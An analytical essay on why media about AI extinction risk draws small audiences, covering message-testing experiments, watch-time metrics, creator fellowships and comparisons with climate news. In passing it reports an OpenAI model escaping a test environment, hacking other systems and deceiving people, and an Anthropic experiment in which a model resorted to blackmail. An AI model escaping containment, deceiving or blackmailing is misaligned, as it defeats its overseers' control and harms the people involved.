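Changing career is a much bigger commitment than watching or donating, so it would be useful to know how many people now working in AI safety first met the subject through a video, podcast or book. Good figures are scarce. Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews about individual researchers' paths into the field. It warns that the interviewees were not a random sample, and that there is survivorship bias because people who tried to enter the field and failed were not interviewed.

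Even a perfect survey of AI risk researchers would only partly show what viewers do next. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers said a video had introduced them to AI risk. If five million people had watched such videos, that would be one researcher for every 50,000 viewers. Some of the 100 would probably have found the subject anyway, through a colleague or a news story. The survey would also miss viewers who tried to enter the field but gave up.

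Some people may give up because they can't find the next step. In the discussion of *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a commenter whose organisation had collected some of the data recalled that many applicants wanted help that they didn't know already existed. The commenter couldn't remember the share but put it between 20% and 70%. Even if it was only 20%, a link to the right organisation could matter as much as another hour of argument.

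The video makers who met Shapira in February had come to AI risk in different ways. One had worked on autonomous ships for the American military, another had helped a startup adopt AI, and a journalist's partner was an AI researcher. The show's producer first heard about the danger from Shapira in person, almost twenty years earlier. None of them said that a programme about extinction had introduced them to the subject, but nobody had asked them directly. Personal contact and work may be more common routes than media, but a dozen introductions at one meeting can't establish that.

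### The dispute over watch time

Watch time could rank channels in the wrong order if a few viewers who change career or write to a politician matter more than millions who only watch. Trazzi made this case in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, a response to Abramovitch and Chen's formula, which multiplies minutes watched by measures of quality. Abramovitch had said the real goal was outcomes such as career changes, protests and letters to the government. Trazzi argued that a good measure should count those outcomes, and proposed replacing minutes with views multiplied by the number of successful requests for action per view.

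The main example was a May 2025 video by Siliconversations, a little-known YouTube channel. It was entirely about how quickly viewers could email their representatives about AI with ControlAI's tool. At most 80,000 views led to at least 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it led to many fewer emails, even though one for every 700 views would have produced 2,000.

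The Rational Animations video almost certainly had more watch time, but the Siliconversations video prompted more emails, which Trazzi attributes to how relentlessly it asked for them. The comparison shows that a video with greater reach can prompt less action, but it is only one pair of videos. One person can send several emails, so fewer than 2,000 people may have acted.

Abramovitch defends watch time by arguing that longer viewing makes action more likely. In this view, few people have ever done anything because of a one-minute clip, but a long podcast or a book can change what someone does with their life. Trazzi's own examples give this some support, since one long interview with Roman Yampolskiy reportedly led many people to join PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI.

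Counting actions also favours those that are quick and easy to count. An email takes 17 seconds, according to the Siliconversations video's title, and ControlAI's tool records it at once. A career change might take years and follow dozens of videos, and it would be hard to say which of them deserved the credit. Trazzi acknowledged this problem, and described learning about "AI 2027" from a podcast, then the original document, then two videos, and finally from editing clips of interviews.

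Watch time is a practical measure because channels already have the figures, whereas they mostly can't trace what viewers do later. Shapira called Doom Debates "the top of the funnel", a place where people discover the subject before looking for a next step, but admitted not knowing which step to recommend. Trazzi suggested asking the organisations that videos link to, such as 80,000 Hours and ControlAI, whether their traffic rose after a video came out. That would count people who click straight away, but not those who act a year later.

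Watch time is still the better guide to how much people want to watch, but the lack of evidence about what viewers do next is a serious problem for a donor deciding what to fund. Messinger estimated that an hour of watching an AI in Context video could be worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. At those rates, the 1.8 million hours people spent on its first two videos would be worth between 6,000 and 600,000 hours of reading.

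## Testing explanations for the small audience

Shows about extinction from AI probably have small audiences mainly because few people follow any serious issue closely, even issues that worry them. About two-thirds of Americans worry about climate change, but only 39% say they hear about it in the media at least once a month. Better titles and presenters can greatly increase a single video's audience, but they haven't yet given these shows large regular audiences. The evidence that the topic of extinction discourages people from watching is weaker than it looks, because the main studies measured willingness to act, not willingness to watch.

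Each explanation makes a prediction, and more than one of them could be partly right.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The subject puts people off | Videos about extinction do badly whoever presents them, and frightening titles lose viewers |
| The titles, presenters or distribution are poor | The same material does much better under a new title or on a popular channel |
| Specialist shows attract few people on any issue | Other worrying issues also have many more worried people than regular followers |

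### Whether the subject puts people off

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes an October 2025 test by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, of 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents saw four random messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, based on how likely each was to make them do something like sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw 60 messages, counting repeats, of which about ten were about existential risk.

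Jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest. The abstract says it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores are relative. A message scores zero if people choose it as the best and the worst equally often, so a low score means that people preferred the other messages, though some may still have found it persuasive. The existential risk messages were shown more than 10,000 times, so random variation in who took part is a fairly small problem. The choice of messages is a bigger problem, because only three represented each theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, while the other two averaged about zero.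 Three different messages about extinction might also have scored better or worse than the ones tested.

The result also supported a strategy that Seismic already favoured. Three months earlier, the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* had argued that the public was ready to act because people expected AI to worsen things they already cared about, such as jobs and relationships. It drew on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Two of the later paper's four authors work for Seismic, but they think the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms in the hope of winning rules, such as safety testing requirements, that would also reduce catastrophic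 risks.

Extinction also came last in a British trial with a stronger design. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, reports that in March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that each score is relative to the highest one, in which case 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

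Messages about jobs came first in Seismic's test. In the British test they came well behind messages about environmental harm, a theme Seismic didn't include. Messages about extinction came last in both countries, even though the two tests used different methods and wording. This is fairly good evidence that warning about extinction is a poor way to get the general public to sign petitions.

The essay also compares behaviour outside the trial. About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes a minute, while attending a protest can take a day. The townspeople also had a specific decision to oppose.

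Neither experiment measured whether people wanted to watch anything. Many people enjoy documentaries about murder without wanting to campaign on policing, and the same could be true of programmes about extinction. Social Change Lab acknowledged in its proposal for the research, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that the project could fail because experimental results may not carry over to real life.

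National averages are also a poor guide to a specialist audience. If 2% of American adults, or about five million people, found extinction more interesting than any other subject, it could still come last in a survey of all adults.

### Implausible or too upsetting

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why messages about extinction might fail. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with things outside their own experience. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence of any of these effects in communication about AI.

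Lack of experience is the explanation with the most support. In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions with dials as they listened. The first script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

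For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like guesswork in the first round now seemed plausible.

If the subject itself repelled people, a more vivid account should have made them less receptive. But the groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, for example by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics less resistant. The participants had also agreed to sit through the messages, so the test can't show whether they would have clicked on a video.

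*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* also suggests that concrete stories work better. In its experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, every story about harm from AI raised readers' concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones. Readers found the stories about a victim more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference. Extinction is harder to write about in this way because it hasn't happened and would have eight billion victims.

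*The Day After*, a film about nuclear war broadcast in 1983, is a possible counterexample, because it influenced public opinion even though most viewers had never experienced a nuclear attack. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* replies that these viewers knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many had lived through the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. On that view, people can engage with a threat to humanity once they have seen a smaller version of it.

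Search data provide weaker evidence. Between August 2021 and September 2025, Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, peaking in late May 2023 when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more when news organisations covered the deaths of people who had been using chatbots. But someone curious about the danger is more likely to search for a person, a film or "AI 2027" than for "AI extinction". The paper calls search data illustrative but limited.

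Until someone explains why two sources report Seismic's survey differently, it is not a good basis for saying that warnings about extinction have backfired by reducing concern. The essay says Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites the same survey as evidence that this concern was holding steady at around 60%. The two sources may be reporting answers to different questions.

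### News avoidance

Many people avoid distressing news of every kind. In an episode of *Our podcast* (2026), researchers at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, said that 42% of people in their international survey sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. They described avoidance as an attitude as much as a behaviour, so some of these people probably still see plenty of news.

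Singh (2026), in *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?*, summarises the reasons people gave for avoiding news in the institute's 2025 survey. The most common was its effect on their mood, at 39%. Another 31% felt worn out by the amount of news, 30% thought there was too much about war and conflict, and 29% too much about politics. If these are percentages of the roughly 40% who avoid news, about 16% of all adults avoid it because of its effect on their mood.

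That is too few to explain why the audience for x-risk media is so small. Suppose extinction is twice as off-putting as ordinary news and drives away a third of the 100 million Americans who are very concerned about human survival. Dividing Doom Debates' YouTube viewing time equally among the remaining 67 million would raise the average from 0.72 to about 1.1 seconds per person a month.

Distress might do more to discourage people from returning than to stop them watching a first video. Viewers could find a film about extinction too upsetting to watch another, which would produce popular videos with few returning viewers. But Google says that regular viewers are a very small share of the audience on many channels, whatever the subject. To detect an effect of distress, a researcher would have to compare return rates on x-risk channels with those on channels of similar size and age that cover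 less distressing subjects.

### Titles, presenters and distribution

ControlAI's experience shows how much distribution matters. One video it paid another creator to make had about 200 times the total views of its own channel in 2025 and early 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI also sponsored an episode of YouTuber Hank Green's popular science series, SciShow, and that the episode had 1.8 million views.

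The SciShow episode on AI got 1.8 million views, but some of those viewers like the series and would have watched an episode on any subject. If a typical episode also gets 1.8 million views, the subject of AI added nothing. If a typical episode gets 500,000, the subject may have more than tripled the audience. One episode's view count isn't enough to tell which is true, but it does show that the subject didn't stop those viewers from starting the video.

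Mithuna's "AI 2027" video is better evidence of interest in the subject because it far outperformed the channel's average. The channel's other videos had the same presenter and subscribers, so the story, the title or YouTube's recommendations drew the extra viewers.

A sponsored video may also contain little about extinction. Some of the videos that AI safety groups support are about how quickly AI is improving or how existing systems behave unexpectedly. Green told the Inquirer that it was important to show viewers a range of opinions, and leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was "silly". Counting every view of such videos as interest in existential risk would overstate the size of the audience for that subject.

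Drew Spartz's video about the Anthropic blackmail experiment comes closer to a controlled test, because the presenter, channel and video stayed the same when the title changed. The video did badly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then reached 10 million views.

Spartz didn't show the two titles to random groups of viewers, so other things may have helped, such as news about the experiment or a change in what YouTube recommended. People are also more likely to report a title change that worked than the many that made no difference. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people avoid anything that reminds them of death. ControlAI also tried to attract viewers by mentioning death in the title "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

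But some of the 10 million views probably came from people who would have clicked on any murder story, whether or not it involved AI. How long viewers stayed and whether they watched another Species video would be better evidence of interest in AI, but only Spartz can see those figures.

The new title was also less accurate. The word "murder" had some basis, since Spartz took it from a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper. But nobody died in the experiment, and a person who saw only the title could easily conclude that an AI had killed someone. Many more people see a YouTube title than click on it, so the misleading version probably appeared on far more than 10 million screens. People who later learn the details may trust future warnings less.

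Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the research group Palisade Research, says people are willing to talk about the danger if the language is plain. Ladish tells strangers in bars and airports that "we might all die", and says they usually want to hear more. They don't understand terms such as "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that makes itself more capable. These are anecdotes from one person, and they may not apply to videos, because it is easier to stop watching a video than to walk away from a conversation.

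Better titles and more popular presenters clearly help people find a video, but there is much less evidence that they create a regular audience. AI in Context had two very successful videos, yet most of its viewers still seemed to come for individual stories.

### Paying creators to cover AI risk

Several organisations are trying to solve the distribution problem by recruiting people who already know how to attract an audience. The Frame Fellowship, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, gave its first group eight weeks of mentoring, funding and production help in early 2026. In return, fellows had to devote 60% of what they published during the programme to AI's effects on society. Videos about workplace automation counted, so they could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction.

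The group had about a dozen members, seven of them women. In the introductions Shapira recorded, one member described reviewing books and "drip-feeding" AI to viewers who were hostile to the subject. Another, Janet Oganah, had made 247 TikTok videos in 233 days, mostly about AI and work, and hoped to lead viewers from practical advice to the larger dangers. About 70% of Oganah's audience are women, while 96% of the Doom Debates audience are men. Fellows like these could reach people whom existing x-risk shows hardly reach.

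They could also provide a good test of demand. A book reviewer who publishes one video about AI risk and ten about novels can compare how they perform with the same presenter and subscribers. If the AI risk videos regularly did worse on a dozen such channels, the subject would be a more likely cause than the packaging.

The Future of Life Institute runs a larger programme, a digital media accelerator launched in 2025. The accelerator has funded 30 projects, and the institute plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The number of projects doesn't show how many people watched or came back.

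Mox, which proposed another fellowship, called such spending "attention arbitrage", meaning that attention is available for much less than it is worth. Mox planned to pay twenty creators to work full time for three months, and estimated that a dollar spent on AI safety videos produces about 120 minutes of viewing. At that rate, the institute's planned budget would produce:

$100,000 × 120 minutes ÷ 60 = 200,000 hours a month

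That is ten times Doom Debates' YouTube viewing. Over a year it would come to 2.4 million hours, nearly a third of the total counted for the main x-risk outlets over more than a decade. Even if only very concerned Americans watched, they would average just 86 seconds each that year.

The real figure could be much lower, because estimates of viewing per dollar come largely from channels that had already found an audience, and many new creators never find one. Some fellows may do far better, since one video can bring in more viewers than the rest of a programme combined.

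### The charge of manufactured alarm

David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' negative feelings about AI. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors accuse AI safety campaigners of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included some of the AI safety movement's largest donors. If these critics are right, donors' spending has created some of the public concern that polls measure, and would partly explain a large audience for media about existential risk.

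The timing rules out the simplest version of this charge, because Pew recorded its largest rise in concern between 2022 and 2023, two years before the Future of Life Institute launched its accelerator. Concern rose again in 2025 and early 2026, when these programmes were under way, so they could have contributed. But total viewing of x-risk channels was tiny compared with the number of worried people, and much of the growing worry was about jobs and schools.

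A broader version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Over the past decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, governments and research groups to take existential risk seriously. Statements and studies from these institutions feed into news coverage, which reaches far more people than any specialist channel. But funding an argument doesn't make it false, and these critics have money at stake too. Sacks, for example, has launched a political fundraising group.

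Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who helped write "AI 2027", replied that campaigners aren't raising the alarm to benefit AI companies, but thought many of them were too close to those companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute pointed out that people across the political spectrum, including Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, supported a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI. That support is evidence of a wide coalition for controlling AI, but many of its members don't share the fear of extinction.

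The fellows' accounts suggest that the programme mostly recruits people who are already worried. Several said that concern had led them to change their videos' subject before they joined. Six of the nine who introduced themselves to Shapira put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 40%. One had turned to AI safety without having an estimate, and the Inquirer reports that most of the group were new to the field's vocabulary. Funding can therefore amplify a creator's existing worry, and it may also attract people who are still forming an opinion.

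Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, made the different criticism that money going to both sides had polarised the debate, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or reject it, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention. The Hoes and Gilardi experiments found no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts the public from present harms, but they didn't study politicians or donors.

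### How many worried people follow climate change

Climate change is a useful comparison because it is also a large, frightening and slow-moving danger, and people have had decades to form habits around it. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) surveyed 1,068 American adults in April. These are some of its results:

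| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| At least "a little" interested in news about global warming's effect on the cost of living | 76% |
| At least somewhat worried about global warming | 66% |
| Hear about it in the media at least once a month | 39% |
| Very worried about it | 29% |
| Hear about it on social media at least once a month | 24% |
| Hear people they know talk about it at least once a month | 17% |
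| Discuss it often with family and friends | 4% |

Even if everyone who reported hearing about global warming at least once a month was worried about it, they would make up only 59% of worried Americans. At least four in ten worried Americans therefore don't report hearing about it that often. The survey also counts people who merely came across the subject, perhaps in a weather report, so the share who deliberately follow it must be smaller.

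The answers about interest could also lead someone planning a channel to expect too large an audience. Between 66% and 76% of Americans said they were at least a little interested in each of twelve kinds of climate story, but being "a little" interested takes no effort, and most of these people evidently don't look for the stories.

Other countries show a similar gap. *Climate Change News Audience Report 2025* (Ejaz, Mukherjee and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of eight countries and found that 47% had seen, read or heard something about climate change in the past week, down from 55% in 2023. In the United States the share had fallen by 11 percentage points since 2022. The true figures could be lower, because the samples came from people online, who tend to be more politically engaged, and respondents may exaggerate their interest in the climate.

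The decline is especially informative because people's interest in climate news had stayed high in most of these countries. Ejaz and colleagues attribute the fall to less climate news on television and less use among people over 45. Use of other sources stayed about the same. If people who got climate news from television had wanted it badly enough, many would have looked elsewhere, and use of other sources should have risen. Many people seem to learn about climate change because a programme they already watch happens to cover it.

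If people treat AI the same way, a documentary on a popular channel or a report on the evening news will reach many more of them than a weekly show about extinction. The Dwarkesh Podcast, which covers AI among other subjects, has a much larger audience than Doom Debates, which is consistent with this. Fewer people also follow any news closely. According to the Reuters Institute, "news lovers", who are very interested in news and follow it often, now make up 20% to 25% of its international sample. The share of people interested in news at all has fallen from nearly two-thirds to less than half in five years.

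The climate comparison shows that most people who worry about an issue don't follow it closely, but the surveys measured attention to climate news in general, not the audience for channels devoted to climate change. X-risk shows could still be doing worse than climate shows, either because extinction is a less appealing subject or because the channels are newer.

Adding up the viewing hours of the main climate channels would help settle this. The 29% of Americans who are very worried about global warming are about 76 million people. To match the 283 seconds of x-risk viewing per very concerned American, those channels would need about six million hours of viewing over a similar period. A total close to six million would suggest that a small audience is normal for a worrying subject, while 60 million would suggest that something specific to AI risk keeps its audience small.
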